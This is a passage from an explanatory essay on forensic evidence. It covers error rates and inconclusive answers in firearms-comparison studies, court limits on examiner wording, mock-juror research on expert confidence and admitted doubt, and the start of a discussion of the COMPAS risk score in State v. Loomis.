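Both research teams published rates close to those in the "correct" column, and the Justice Department's figure of less than 1 percent for firearms is the same kind of rate. PCAST left out the inconclusive answers. The evidence scholar David Kaye quotes its advice that examiners tell courts the error rate is 1 in 66, with an upper confidence limit of 1 in 46.

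None of these rates is the chance that a particular identification is wrong. Baldwin's examiners made 1,097 identifications, and 22 of them, or 2 percent, were false. A third of their comparisons were true matches. If only a tenth had been true matches, and the examiners had performed equally well, about 8 percent of their identifications would have been false.

### Is "inconclusive" an error?

Monson and colleagues at the FBI argue that an inconclusive answer can't be wrong because it makes no claim about which gun fired the bullet. Bullets flatten on impact, cartridge cases corrode, and dirt can keep a mark from forming. An examiner who had to choose from such evidence would sometimes implicate the wrong person, so Monson and colleagues call inconclusive answers "a check against bad Identifications".

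David Faigman, a law school dean who testified for the defence in *Abruquah*, objected that every comparison in these studies had a true answer. The examiners knew that a wrong answer would count against them and an inconclusive one wouldn't, so they could protect their scores by abstaining. In Baldwin's study, 45 examiners answered "inconclusive" to all ten different-gun comparisons and so had no false positives, while 96 never gave that answer. Faigman counted every inconclusive answer in the FBI study as an error. For same-gun and different-gun comparisons together, he got error rates of 53 percent for bullets and 44 percent for cartridge cases, which he compared to "flipping a coin".

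Faigman is right about the incentive, but comparing the examiners to a coin flip is misleading. Flipping a coin would produce a false identification in half of the comparisons involving different guns, while these examiners made one in less than 1 percent. Counting every inconclusive answer as an error treats an examiner who says "I can't tell" as if they had helped convict an innocent person.

Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich, who study forensic decisions, proposed in 2020 that an inconclusive answer should count as an error only if the marks were good enough to support a definite answer. A panel of experts, or the majority of the examiners tested, would decide which marks were good enough. The majority may be mistaken, however. Monson and colleagues cite a palm-print study in which 45 identifications contradicted a consensus of exclusion, and the consensus was wrong in 36 of those cases.

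In *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (2024), Swofford, Lund, Iyer and colleagues at the National Institute of Standards and Technology think the argument over how to score inconclusive answers is a mistake. They imagine one method that always answers "inconclusive" and another that always gives the right definite answer. If only wrong definite answers count as errors, both have an error rate of zero, though the first is useless and the second is perfect. They argue that no pair of error rates can describe a method with three possible answers, so researchers should publish how often examiners gave each answer for same-gun and for different-gun comparisons.

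Publishing the full table is the best of the proposals because it lets readers calculate whichever rate they need. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) suggests also using such data to calculate a likelihood ratio for each answer. Baldwin's examiners made an identification in 98.6 percent of same-gun comparisons and 1.0 percent of different-gun ones, a ratio of about 98. The FBI study gives about 109 for bullets and 81 for cartridge cases. On ENFSI's scale, the ratios of 81 and 98 count as "moderate" support and 109 as "moderately strong". An examiner who follows the Justice Department's guidelines may describe the same identification as "extremely strong support", the top category on ENFSI's scale.

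These ratios are averages over many examiners and comparisons. They may be too high for a damaged bullet and too low for a very clear mark, and they don't count guns that an examiner could rule out on class characteristics alone.

Inconclusive answers are also evidence, because examiners give them more often when the items came from different guns. In Baldwin's study they were about 33 times more common for cartridge cases from different guns than for those from the same gun, and in the FBI study they were two to three times more common. They favoured the defendant in all three sets of comparisons, though a juror might reasonably take "inconclusive" as neutral. Guyll and colleagues found the same pattern in their own study and want prosecutors to disclose inconclusive results to the defence.

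### Abstaining in tests and in casework

A study's low error rate is misleading if examiners answer "inconclusive" more often in the study than in real cases. If Baldwin's examiners, working on real cases, had turned just one in ten of their inconclusive answers on different guns into identifications, their false positive rate would have been 4.4 percent instead of 1.0 percent.

The Supreme Court of Maryland had no evidence that examiners abstain as often in casework as in open tests, and some reason to doubt that they do. When a second examiner in the FBI study received a pair of bullets from different guns, they chose the same category as the first only 30.9 percent of the time, counting inconclusive A, B and C as separate categories. Yet James Hamby, a prosecution expert with almost 50 years in the field, testified that he couldn't recall a real case in which the second examiner had disagreed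 with the first, and that the second examiner knows the first one's answer. The Justice Department had relied on this kind of check by a second examiner in 2020.

Examiners may also have abstained more in the studies for innocent reasons. Several told Monson and colleagues that they found it hard to eliminate a gun they couldn't test-fire themselves, and 7 percent worked for laboratories that don't allow eliminations based on individual characteristics.

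The most direct evidence comes from a Houston laboratory that slipped test samples into its examiners' ordinary work. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the examiners reached 570 conclusions, none of them unsatisfactory, and answered "inconclusive" in 40.3 percent of the comparisons that had a definite answer. These examiners evidently did abstain when they thought the case was real. But the study covers only one laboratory, and a laboratory that tests its staff in secret may be more careful than most. The Maryland court declined to consider the study because the trial judge had never seen it.

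### What an error rate has to specify

An error rate means little without a description of the test. In a study led by Hamby, 697 examiners matched bullets to ten barrels, and every bullet had come from one of the ten. They misidentified none of 10,455 bullets. But an examiner in a *closed-set* test like this can choose the closest match among the ten, whereas in a real case the police may never have found the right gun. Results also depend on the make of gun. In the FBI study, examiners correctly identified 89.7 percent of same-gun bullet pairs from Berettas but only 56.6 percent from Rugers.

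The difficulty of the questions can change the error rate just as much. Collaborative Testing Services sells proficiency tests that laboratories use to check their staff, and examiners rarely make mistakes on them. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes a 2023 test on which examiners made many more. About 280 examiners compared four bullets with samples from a known gun, which had fired none of the four. Three of the bullets came from a single other gun, and the false positive rate for these was 19.2 percent. The fourth came from an obviously different type of gun, and 98 percent of examiners eliminated it. Including this easy comparison would have lowered the overall false positive rate to 14.5 percent, with no change in the examiners' skill.

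The 2023 test also shows how rules on abstention affect the answers examiners give. About half the answers on the three harder bullets were inconclusive, and the company marked them as correct. Leaving them out raises the false positive rate to 37 percent, and counting them as errors raises it to 68 percent. One examiner had planned to answer "inconclusive" but believed the laboratory's new manual no longer allowed it, so gave the nearest definite answer. Other examiners had assumed that at least one bullet must match.

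Finally, an average error rate can hide large differences between examiners. Five of the 218 examiners in Baldwin's study made 20 of the 22 false identifications. Most examiners are therefore more accurate than the average suggests, but a defendant has no way of knowing whether the examiner in their case is among the five.

A judge could learn much more about Baldwin's study from a full description than from "1 percent". The description might be that 218 volunteers compared cartridge cases from new Ruger pistols of one model, wrongly matched 1 percent of those from different guns, and called another 34 percent inconclusive. A lawyer could then ask whether the gun at issue was a new Ruger.

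Scurich and Albright would go further and have examiners rate their confidence in every answer. Researchers could then directly measure how well each examiner separates same-gun from different-gun pairs, regardless of how readily that examiner answers "inconclusive". They could also use the ratings to check calibration.

### Court-imposed wording, from *Glynn* to *Abruquah*

Until about 2008, most American courts accepted firearms identifications without much question, and in 2007 one judge let an examiner claim "a 100% degree of certainty". But in *United States v. Glynn* (2008), a federal judge in New York let the examiner tell the jury only that pieces of ammunition had "more likely than not" come from one gun.

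That wording is modest, but it is the wrong kind of claim because it concerns the posterior odds, which depend on the prior odds as well as the marks. An identification with a likelihood ratio of 100 makes a gun more likely than not to be the source only if the prior odds were better than 1 to 100. If the police had picked the gun at random from thousands of the same model, "more likely than not" would be an overstatement.

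Most judges who imposed limits in the next few years restricted only claims of certainty. In *United States v. Willock* (2010), the court let an examiner testify to a "match" as long as he didn't say how certain he was. Paul Grimm, who had recommended that ruling as a magistrate judge, went further in *United States v. Medley* (2018), after the PCAST report. He allowed the examiner to say that the marks were "consistent with" those from the recovered gun, but not that the gun had fired the cartridges.

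In *United States v. Shipp* (2019), a federal judge allowed testimony that the marks were "consistent with" the gun, meaning that the gun "cannot be excluded" as the source. According to *Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024), a Washington, D.C. judge also limited testimony to "cannot be excluded" in a 2019 murder case in which one of the paper's authors had been an expert. In *United States v. Adams* (2020), a judge in Oregon allowed only limited testimony about what the examiner had observed. Judges who set such strict limits were still a minority.

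*Abruquah* began with the 2012 murder of Ivan Aguirre-Herrera, who was shot five times in the house he shared with Kobina Abruquah. Abruquah owned a Taurus revolver, and McVeigh, the examiner from *Medley*, compared four bullets and a fragment with test shots from it. The trial judge had barred McVeigh from claiming any level of certainty but let him give an identification, so he told the jury without qualification that all five "at some point had been fired from" the revolver. The jury convicted Abruquah.

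In June 2023 the Supreme Court of Maryland ordered a new trial by four votes to three. According to the Office of the State Reporter's *Amicus Curiarum* (2023), the court found an "analytical gap", a concept from *Joiner*, between that testimony and what the studies could support. The judges accepted that false identifications were rare in the studies, and called this the most persuasive evidence for admitting the testimony. But they thought the rate was unreliable because it depended on how inconclusive answers were counted. Counting just the inconclusive "A" answers for different-gun bullets in the FBI study as false matches would raise the rate from 0.7 to 10.13 percent. The judges also had little information on how Taurus revolvers compared with the guns in the studies.

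The court decided that the method could support testimony that marks were consistent or inconsistent with a particular gun. AFTE objected that the majority had minimised the role of jurors and been vague about what counts as "unqualified" testimony. The complaint about vagueness is fair, because the trial judge had already banned claims of certainty and McVeigh had made none, yet the majority still considered the testimony unqualified. In a later Maryland murder case, an appeals court approved testimony that a single unknown gun "could not be excluded" as the source of evidence from two crime scenes, according to Mealey's *Maryland Firearms Examiner's Testimony Is Admissible Under Abruquah, Court Says* (2025).

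Other courts have not settled on one wording. In *US v. Graham* (2024), a U.S. District Court judge admitted a firearms opinion but relied on the 2023 amendment to Rule 702 to limit the examiner's testimony to what the Justice Department's guidelines allow. Those guidelines still permit a "source identification". Canadian courts have routinely admitted firearms comparisons for almost a century without much scrutiny, according to an article by Sara Gordon that Legal Theory Blog summarises in *Gordon on Gatekeeping Forensic Firearms Evidence in Canada* (2026).

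### Which wording changed verdicts

The judges in *Medley*, *Shipp* and *Abruquah* all treated "consistent with" as a real limit. Garrett, Scurich and Crozier (2020), in *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony*, tested whether such wording makes a difference. In one experiment, they gave mock jurors a criminal case and varied how the examiner worded the conclusion. In a second, they tested whether cross-examination changed the jurors' opinions.

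Only the phrase "cannot exclude the defendant's gun" significantly reduced guilty verdicts, and it also lowered jurors' estimates of how likely it was that the gun had fired the bullet. Softer ways of declaring a match did neither, and cross-examination did not change these results. CSAFE quotes the researchers' conclusion that examiners can word their findings more cautiously without losing credibility or convictions. Prosecutors therefore have little reason to resist the milder limits on wording, which also do little to help defendants.

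Scurich and Garrett later worked with Faigman, the defence expert from *Abruquah*, on two further studies. A judge relied on the results in *State v. Kimberley*, and Stetson University (2025) reproduces the figures for the second study:

| Examiner's wording | Mock jurors who voted guilty |
| --- | --- |
| identification | 47.3% |
| "consistent with" | 47.6% |
| "cannot exclude" | 32.7% |

The *Kimberley* judge barred the examiner's identification opinion, partly because of these results and partly because the method was subjective and had no conclusive error rate. Garrett, Scurich and Faigman appear to have published this research in 2025 as *Ineffectiveness of the "Consistent with" Judicial Limitation on Forensic Firearm Identification Testimony*.

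The judge in *Shipp* treated "consistent with" and "cannot be excluded" as equivalent, but the mock jurors did not. Jurors probably take "consistent with" to mean that the bullet matches, whereas "cannot be excluded" suggests that the examiner tried to rule the gun out and failed. In Maryland, the court endorsed "consistent with" and an appeals court has since approved "could not be excluded", so a trial judge's choice between the two could affect the verdict.

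An examiner could truthfully say "cannot exclude" after finding extensive agreement between the marks or after finding almost nothing to compare, so the wording isn't more accurate just because it leads to fewer convictions. In the studies, the likelihood ratio for an identification was about 100, while an inconclusive answer was more likely when the guns were different. If examiners must use the same words for both, jurors can't tell which conclusion the examiner reached, or whether the examiner discriminates well between guns or not at all. "Consistent with" has the same fault, and on this evidence jurors are as ready to convict after hearing it as after hearing a plain identification. An examiner could avoid both problems by stating which of AFTE's conclusions they reached and how often examiners in comparable tests reached it when the guns were the same and when they were different.

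## How jurors respond to experts who admit doubt

An expert who is honest with jurors about a method's errors may lose influence with them. In the survey that Capra quotes, most lawyers said it mattered how adamantly an expert supported the lawyer's position, so an expert who expects candour to reduce their influence has a reason to keep quiet about errors. Psychologists have studied this effect with *mock jurors*, people who read or watch a simulated trial and give a verdict. A moderate tone seems to reduce an expert's influence only a little, but admitting that a particular match could be wrong often reduces it a good deal. Jurors also have trouble telling good testimony from bad, and most of the remedies researchers have tried work only partly.

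### A confident manner

Cramer, Brodsky and DeCoster (2009), in *Expert Witness Confidence and Juror Personality*, filmed actors playing a prosecution expert at a sentencing hearing. The expert always said that a convicted murderer was likely to commit more violence, but delivered the opinion in one of three ways:

- **Low confidence:** his voice shook, he corrected himself and he asked the lawyer to repeat questions.
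- **Medium confidence:** he spoke clearly at a moderate pace and said he was "reasonably certain".
- **High confidence:** he spoke loudly and fast, leaned forward and said "I am certain".

The 299 students who watched found the medium-confidence version the most credible. The version explained about half of the variation in their ratings, but nearly all of that came from the nervous expert's low ratings. Judging from the reported p-value, the medium-confidence expert scored only about a third of a standard deviation higher than the high-confidence one.

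Oddly, the students did not think the high-confidence expert was any more confident than the medium one, but they liked and trusted him less. They may have been reacting to his loud, hurried delivery rather than the word "certain". The experiment can't show which, because the wording and delivery changed together. The phrase "reasonably certain" is also barely an admission of doubt.

In *The Message or the Messenger*, Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025) kept the content of expert testimony fixed and changed only the delivery. Their three experiments had 1,853 mock jurors in total. In the third, participants read testimony about touch DNA, the genetic traces people leave on things they handle. One version of the expert explained it clearly and confidently, while the other was less fluent, with "like" scattered through the sentences. The clear version raised ratings of the expert's expertise,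 but the difference explained only 3 percent of the variation in those ratings, and it had no overall effect on verdicts. Jurors who rated the expert more highly convicted more often. But the researchers couldn't assign those ratings at random, so jurors who already leaned towards guilt may have thought better of the expert as a result.

An expert's manner affects jurors' opinions of the expert more reliably than it affects their decisions. An expert can be both fluent and modest, which is probably a good approach for anyone with doubts to explain. However, neither experiment tested a poised expert with serious doubts.

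### Admitting that a match could be wrong

Garrett and Mitchell (2013), in *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence*, tested that more directly. They had 1,252 people read a few lines online about a masked man who had robbed a convenience store. One group read nothing about fingerprints, and 15 other groups each read a different statement from an examiner. Participants rated how likely it was that the defendant was the robber, from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely), with 4 meaning even odds. Those who had read about fingerprints also estimated the chance that he had left prints at the scene.

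| What the examiner said | Defendant is the robber (1–7) | Defendant left prints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no fingerprint evidence | 3.16 | not asked |
| a plain match (average of five wordings) | 4.38 | 63% |
| a match with claims of certainty or rigour (average of six) | 4.45 | 65% |
| a match, but possibly someone else's print | 3.50 | 49% |
| inconclusive | 3.03 | 38% |
| the print came from someone else | 3.06 | 42% |

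Claims of certainty barely raised an examiner's rating. An examiner who put the chance of two people sharing a fingerprint at one in 10 to the 86th power got a rating of 4.57, while one who said only that the prints "matched" got 4.54.

The admission of doubt removed nearly three quarters of the effect of a plain match. The remaining effect was too small to distinguish statistically from having no fingerprint evidence. The participants had no way of knowing whether the chance of error was one in ten or one in a million. The examiner had also just identified the print as the defendant's, so adding that it might be somebody else's may have sounded like a retraction. This may explain why participants seem to have overreacted, since a match that is wrong one time in a hundred is still strong evidence.

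In a second experiment, with 689 Americans, the admission weakened the fingerprint evidence less. Some participants in the first had pointed out that the defendant might have been a customer, so Garrett and Mitchell moved the print to the robber's gun. This time every examiner mentioned error. Half said they had never made a mistake and that the chance of one here was "infinitesimal". The others said that examiners do sometimes make mistakes and that the defendant might not be the source. The average rating was 5.41 when the examiner claimed never to have made a mistake, 4.91 when the examiner admitted possible error, and 3.30 when there was no fingerprint evidence. The admission reduced the evidence's effect by about a quarter, and the choice between the two statements explained about 4 percent of the variation in ratings.

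Garrett and Mitchell also had some examiners describe their procedure first. They write in their abstract that this reduced the impact of the admission, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The description stressed that no two people have the same ridges and that a second examiner checks each match, but it did not mention how often examiners are right. If the effect is real, one drawback is that a reassuring description could offset an honest warning without giving jurors any reason to be reassured.

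Other researchers have found the same lopsided pattern. *Certainty & Uncertainty in Reporting Fingerprint Evidence* reports an experiment in which people gave less weight to a weaker conclusion that the science could better justify, but did not give more weight to very strong language. With bite marks, McQuiston-Surrett and Saks found in 2008 that "matched" and "consistent with" persuaded people more than "probable" or a "reasonable scientific certainty", although experts regard the last two as stronger claims. A rule that made experts volunteer the possibility of error would therefore probably weaken prosecutors' cases more than the milder limits on firearms testimony do.

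### Why the results on admitted error conflict

Experiments disagree about whether admitting a risk of error matters. In a 2009 experiment on hair evidence, McQuiston-Surrett and Saks told participants about the limits of the expert's method, either through cross-examination or through an instruction from the judge, and neither made a difference. In Jonathan Koehler's 2011 experiment on a shoeprint match, the expert lost influence by admitting a risk of error when questioned by their own side, but not when the same kind of risk came out in cross-examination. Garrett and Mitchell describe both experiments and designed their own partly to settle the disagreement.

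Nicholas Schweitzer, a psychologist at Arizona State University, ran a more realistic test for the National Institute of Justice (*Jurors' Judgments About Forensic Identification Evidence, Arizona, 2011-2014*; Schweitzer, 2021). His participants were adults in the Phoenix area who were eligible for jury service, including some whom a court had just turned away as jurors. They watched a filmed trial of 35 to 40 minutes, gave their own views, deliberated as a group and then answered more questions. One trial was for rape and depended on a bite mark, while the other was for attempted murder and depended on fingerprints on a mug.

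In one of three experiments, the expert in some versions admitted that identifications can be mistaken. *Study of Juror Judgments* (Martin and Moore, 2018) reports that the admission lowered the value of the bite-mark evidence but made the fingerprint analysis more credible.

| Experiment | Evidence | How jurors heard about error | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McQuiston-Surrett and Saks, 2009 | hair | cross-examination or judge's instruction | no effect |
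| Koehler, 2011 | shoeprint | expert's own side asked | less persuasive |
| Koehler, 2011 | shoeprint | cross-examination | no effect |
| Garrett and Mitchell | fingerprint | either side asked | less persuasive |
| Schweitzer | bite mark | expert conceded it | less valuable |
| Schweitzer | fingerprint | expert conceded it | more credible |

Part of the explanation may be that the experts conceded different things. Garrett and Mitchell's examiner said that the print in the case might not be the defendant's. Schweitzer's expert conceded that forensic identifications in general may be wrong, which jurors can accept as honest without doubting the case at hand. General warnings about a method may fail for the same reason, because jurors can believe that hair comparison has limits and still believe the comparison made in their case.

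Martin and Moore repeat Schweitzer's own suggestion that jurors already trusted fingerprints more than bite marks. People do bring such views with them. In Garrett and Mitchell's first experiment, 93 percent of participants believed that every person's fingerprints are unique. In *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence* (2020), by Garrett, Crozier and Grady, 897 mock jurors read testimony about either a fingerprint or a voice comparison, and the odds of a guilty verdict were about seven times as high with the fingerprint. A small concession may make an expert seem frank if jurors are already sure of the method, but it may confirm a suspicion if the method is unfamiliar. This is plausible, but it can't explain why the fingerprint examiners in Garrett and Mitchell's experiments lost influence.

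An expert's wording may also affect jurors. McQuiston-Surrett and Saks found that words such as "match" counted against the defendant more heavily than probabilities did, while Koehler found no difference between the two. Numbers might persuade less partly because jurors can't always use them. *Juror comprehension of forensic expert testimony* (Eldridge, 2019) describes a test in which people had to work out how many residents of a city of 500,000 would share a hair type. In the hardest version they had to multiply 500,000 by 0.001, and only about a quarter got the answer, 500.

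The phrasing of a number also affects how jurors respond. "The probability of a chance match is 1 in 100,000" sounds damning. "Out of every 100,000 people, one will match" states the same fact but encourages jurors to picture the 20 people who would match in a city with two million adults. An expert who switches from words to numbers may therefore lose influence because the number reveals real doubt, because jurors ignore it, or because it makes them think of other suspects. Verbal scales can also mislead jurors, for example through the weak evidence effect.

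### When a confident witness turns out to be wrong

In all these experiments the expert admitted that an error was possible, but nobody showed that one had happened. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes work by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues on what happens when a witness does get something wrong.

In one experiment, 48 students read one of four versions of a trial transcript about a campus theft. The main witness was either absolutely sure or admitted being uncertain, and in half the versions the witness mistakenly said the thief left an hour and a half earlier than he did. The students found the sure witness more credible when there was no mistake, but the uncertain witness more credible when there was one. They were as likely to return a guilty verdict when an uncertain prosecution witness had made the mistake as when a confident one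 hadn't.

In a second experiment, 103 participants compared two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. At first, the participants believed the confident witness. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they believed the unconfident one instead.

Tenney and colleagues concluded that people trust calibrated witnesses, meaning those whose confidence matches their accuracy. This is encouraging for honest experts, but the evidence is limited. The participants couldn't really measure calibration from a single slip, but they noticed a mismatch between confidence and accuracy and penalised it. The first experiment had only about a dozen students per version, and the witnesses were reporting what they had seen, not giving expert opinions.

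Jurors also have to find out about the mistake. They can check a witness's story against the victim's, but they hardly ever learn whether a fingerprint examiner's match was correct. Until a mistake is exposed, the witness who sounds sure keeps the advantage. An overconfident expert in a field where errors rarely surface might never face the penalty that Tenney found. Someone who gets advice from the same source every week and sees the outcomes is much better able to impose that penalty.

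### Telling good testimony from bad

In experiments described in *Communicating Forensic Science* (Schweitzer, 2015), jurors mostly judged the expert rather than the quality of the expert's method. They relied heavily on the expert's experience and claimed certainty. They seemed insensitive to whether the technique had been scientifically validated and to evidence that it was known to produce errors. Schweitzer found this troubling because there is no evidence that more experienced forensic scientists are more accurate. The published summaries give no effect sizes, and Martin and Moore add that the expert's experience did not seem to change the juries' verdicts.

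How certain the expert claimed to be affected jurors in Schweitzer's study but not in Garrett and Mitchell's. Schweitzer varied how sure the expert was, and jurors may hear a less certain expert as admitting doubt. Garrett and Mitchell mostly added emphasis to claims of a match that were already unqualified. If jurors did hear lower certainty as doubt, the two results agree, because jurors reacted to doubt and not to extra emphasis.

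Experiments on experts' knowledge have given odd results. Parrott and colleagues (2015), in *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge*, showed 136 students a five-minute video of either a more or a less knowledgeable expert. The students noticed the difference, but it had little practical effect on their decisions, and they liked the less knowledgeable expert more. In *The Impact of Expert Witness Knowledge on Perceived Credibility*, an experiment from October 2025, participants were more likely to find a defendant not guilty by reason of insanity after reading the less qualified expert's testimony. They may have seen the better qualified expert as a hired gun.

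Younan and Martire (2021), in *Likeability and Expert Persuasion*, got a better result by giving jurors far more information. Across two experiments, 456 people considered a psychologist's opinion that a murderer would be violent again. The good expert had 14 years of specialist experience, had interviewed the defendant for 15 hours and had been right in 90 to 94 percent of tested assessments. The poor expert had two years' experience and had interviewed the defendant for 30 minutes, and nobody had tested his accuracy. Participants found the poor expert less persuasive. They also rated an unfriendly expert lower, whatever the quality of the evidence.

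The good expert admitted that risk assessments are not 100 percent accurate, while the poor one mentioned no limits. So an expert can admit limits and still be the more persuasive, at least with a tested record. But Younan and Martire changed eight features at once, including some credentials, so their participants may have been swayed by the Yale doctorate and ignored the accuracy figures. Younan and Martire make a similar criticism of earlier work, in which the "likeable" experts were also the ones who acknowledged uncertainty. Some of the apparent effect of likeability may therefore have come from admitting uncertainty.

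Jurors who recognise good testimony don't always act on it. In *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, participants rated testimony based on research as stronger than testimony based on clinical intuition, but their verdicts did not consistently follow their ratings.

### Cross-examination and opposing experts

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court relied on cross-examination to expose shaky evidence. McQuiston-Surrett and Saks (2008) reviewed the research in *Communicating Opinion Evidence in the Forensic Identification Sciences* and found that cross-examination and opposing experts counter an expert's influence only to a limited extent. How well cross-examination works may depend largely on what the lawyer asks.

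*Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) used a case, much like *Joiner*, in which a worker blamed PCBs for his colon cancer. The 192 students sat on 32 juries of six and heard two experts. One relied on a sound study of rats, and the other on a study with no control group, unrealistic doses and no peer review. The sound study favoured the worker for half the participants and the company for the other half. Every jury heard the lawyers attack both experts' credentials, fees and history of testifying. Half also heard a lawyer point out the flaws in the weaker study.

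Pointing out the flaws made jurors trust the weaker expert less. After deliberating, jurors who had heard about the flaws rated that expert's credibility at 3.5 out of 6, compared with 4.4 among those who hadn't. They also rated the better expert slightly higher, so they had not turned against experts in general. The effect on verdicts is less clear. Salerno and colleagues scored each juror from 1 (completely confident in the verdict that the flawed study supported) to 22 (completely confident in the other verdict). Their statistical model estimated a benefit of about 4 points, but the raw averages differed by only 1 point, both before and after deliberation. Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that the sound study supported.

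When the lawyers attacked only credentials and fees, deliberation did not reliably help. Students who disliked effortful thinking tended to become less accurate as they talked, although this drop narrowly missed statistical significance. A jury was more likely to reach the better verdict when the members who already favoured it spent more of their time discussing the experts' credentials, presumably because this won over jurors who hadn't followed the science.

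Unlike many real jurors, these jurors had someone to find the flaws and explain them clearly, and a better study for comparison. In a criminal trial with one forensic examiner and no defence expert, a lawyer may get the examiner to agree that errors happen, but jurors still have no alternative to the match the examiner reported.

CSAFE describes an experiment by Mitchell and Garrett in which 1,716 adults considered a mock robbery trial where a defence expert answered the prosecution's fingerprint examiner. The defence expert either explained the general risk of error in comparing prints, or examined the print and found it unfit for comparison, or examined it and concluded that it wasn't the defendant's. All three kinds of testimony changed how jurors saw the prosecution's evidence, and the two based on examining the print had the most effect. CSAFE concludes that a rebuttal expert may educate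 jurors better than cross-examination does. But a rebuttal may not make them more accurate, because a mistaken or partisan one could sway them just as much.

### Instructions and a training video

A judge's instruction is the easiest remedy, but it made no difference in the hair experiment or when LaBat and colleagues tested special instructions for fingerprint testimony. One likely reason is that the instructions in the fingerprint experiment came after the trial, when jurors had already formed a view of the expert.

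LaBat's team had more success with a video that jurors watched beforehand. In about four and a half minutes, a narrator explains what a forensic expert does, how examiners compare prints, and which statements the Justice Department's guidelines allow or forbid. *Juries that don't understand forensic science can send innocent people to prison* (LaBat, Goldfarb and colleagues, 2023) opens with the case of Ledura Watkins, an innocent man who lost more than 41 years after a jury convicted him of murder in 1976. The only physical evidence was a single hair, but the expert claimed "reasonable scientific certainty" and said he had never been wrong.

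In the team's first experiment, participants read five improper statements, and those who had watched the video rated both the statements and the expert lower. That could have meant only that the video made people distrust experts. The second experiment, a mock trial, therefore included good testimony as well as bad. Among jurors who had seen the video, the rule-breaking expert scored lower on every measure:

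| Rating | Difference in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| expert's credibility | −0.52 | −0.78 to −0.27 |
| expert's trustworthiness | −0.67 | −0.92 to −0.42 |
| expert's knowledge | −0.54 | −0.80 to −0.29 |
| how convincing the testimony was | −0.41 | −0.66 to −0.16 |
| validity of the testimony | −0.60 | −0.86 to −0.35 |

*Improving juror assessments of forensic testimony and its effects on decision-making* reports that these medium-sized effects did not carry over to ratings of the print evidence or to verdicts. The jurors may have been reasonable, since both experts said the print was the defendant's and a boastful examiner can still be right. The video taught jurors to recognise forbidden phrases, which is useful, but it didn't teach them how to tell whether the comparison was sound. An examiner who learned to avoid those phrases would pass the jurors'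 check with the same match and the same error rate.

Changes in verdicts are also harder to detect than changes in ratings. A verdict has only two values, so a juror whose confidence in guilt falls from 90 to 75 percent may still convict. If researchers compared two groups of 250 mock jurors each, and about half of the jurors convicted, the conviction rates would have to differ by about 9 percentage points to be statistically significant. A remedy that spared one innocent defendant in 20 from conviction would therefore probably appear ineffective.

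### How far to trust simulated trials

Mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison. Many are also unlike a real jury. The average age in Cramer's experiment was 19, and Garrett and Mitchell paid people 25 or 50 cents to read a few lines. Some of those readers may not have been concentrating. After learning that the print at the scene came from someone else, they still put the chance that the defendant had left his prints there at 42 percent on average. (Some may have supposed that he left other prints, or that the police must have had a reason to arrest him.)

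Short mock cases probably exaggerate the effect of whatever the researcher varies. If a fingerprint is almost the only evidence, one sentence about error carries more weight than it would in a trial with 20 witnesses. Leaving out deliberation can make an effect look too small. In another of Schweitzer's experiments, evidence that the defendant was innocent had little influence on jurors at first, but after they deliberated it mattered as much as the expert's experience. These experiments are therefore a more reliable guide to the direction of an effect in real trials than to its size.

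The best-supported finding is that emphatic claims add little to the weight jurors give a plain statement that two samples match. Different teams have found this with fingerprints and firearms, and it fits the Koolmees experiment, in which mock jurors hardly noticed when an expert breached the guidelines. There is reasonably good evidence that experts lose influence when they say a particular match could be wrong, but the evidence on general statements about a method's limits is mixed. Only two small experiments cited here support Tenney's result, and neither involved expert witnesses. Detailed criticism of a method and rebuttal experts have worked better as remedies than jury instructions, and nobody has yet shown that the video changes a verdict.

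Almost all of these experiments measure how much testimony influences jurors, not how accurately jurors judge it. The researchers invented the robbery and the fingerprint, so the question of the defendant's guilt has no true answer, and no one can know whether jurors discounted a candid examiner too much or too little. Salerno and colleagues came closest to testing accuracy by making one study plainly better than the other. Researchers could go further by giving mock jurors real comparisons from studies like Baldwin's, in which the source of every cartridge case is known, and checking whether an examiner's admission of doubt helps them tell true matches from false ones.

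## The written warnings on a risk score in State v. Loomis

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court required warnings for judges rather than jurors. Judges in the state were sentencing people with the help of a computer program that predicts who will commit another crime. The defendant argued that this violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The court let judges keep using the program's scores, but only with a standard list of written warnings attached.

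### How the score reached the judge

Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis said he had only driven it afterwards, and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges of fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three charges, but the judge could still take them into account.

Before sentencing, the judge ordered a background report, which came with a COMPAS risk assessment. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a program that the company Northpointe designed to help corrections staff place, supervise and treat offenders. It uses the offender's criminal file and an interview to score the risks of pretrial, general and violent reoffending, each from one to ten. Northpointe keeps the formula secret. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a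 review of research on judges and risk scores, reports that attempts to reconstruct the formula suggest it roughly adds up weighted factors, as older statistical tools do.

Loomis scored high on all three scales. The report already carried a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison, but the prosecutor told the judge that they were "factors in determining the appropriate sentence". The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five of supervision. So one written warning had apparently failed before the case reached the Supreme Court, although the judge later said he would have passed the same sentence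 without the score.

### Loomis's argument and the court's answer

Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he couldn't check the score's accuracy without seeing the formula. He also claimed a right to an individual sentence, not one based on how similar people had behaved, and objected that COMPAS took his gender into account. A defence expert testified that the judge didn't know whether the program was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

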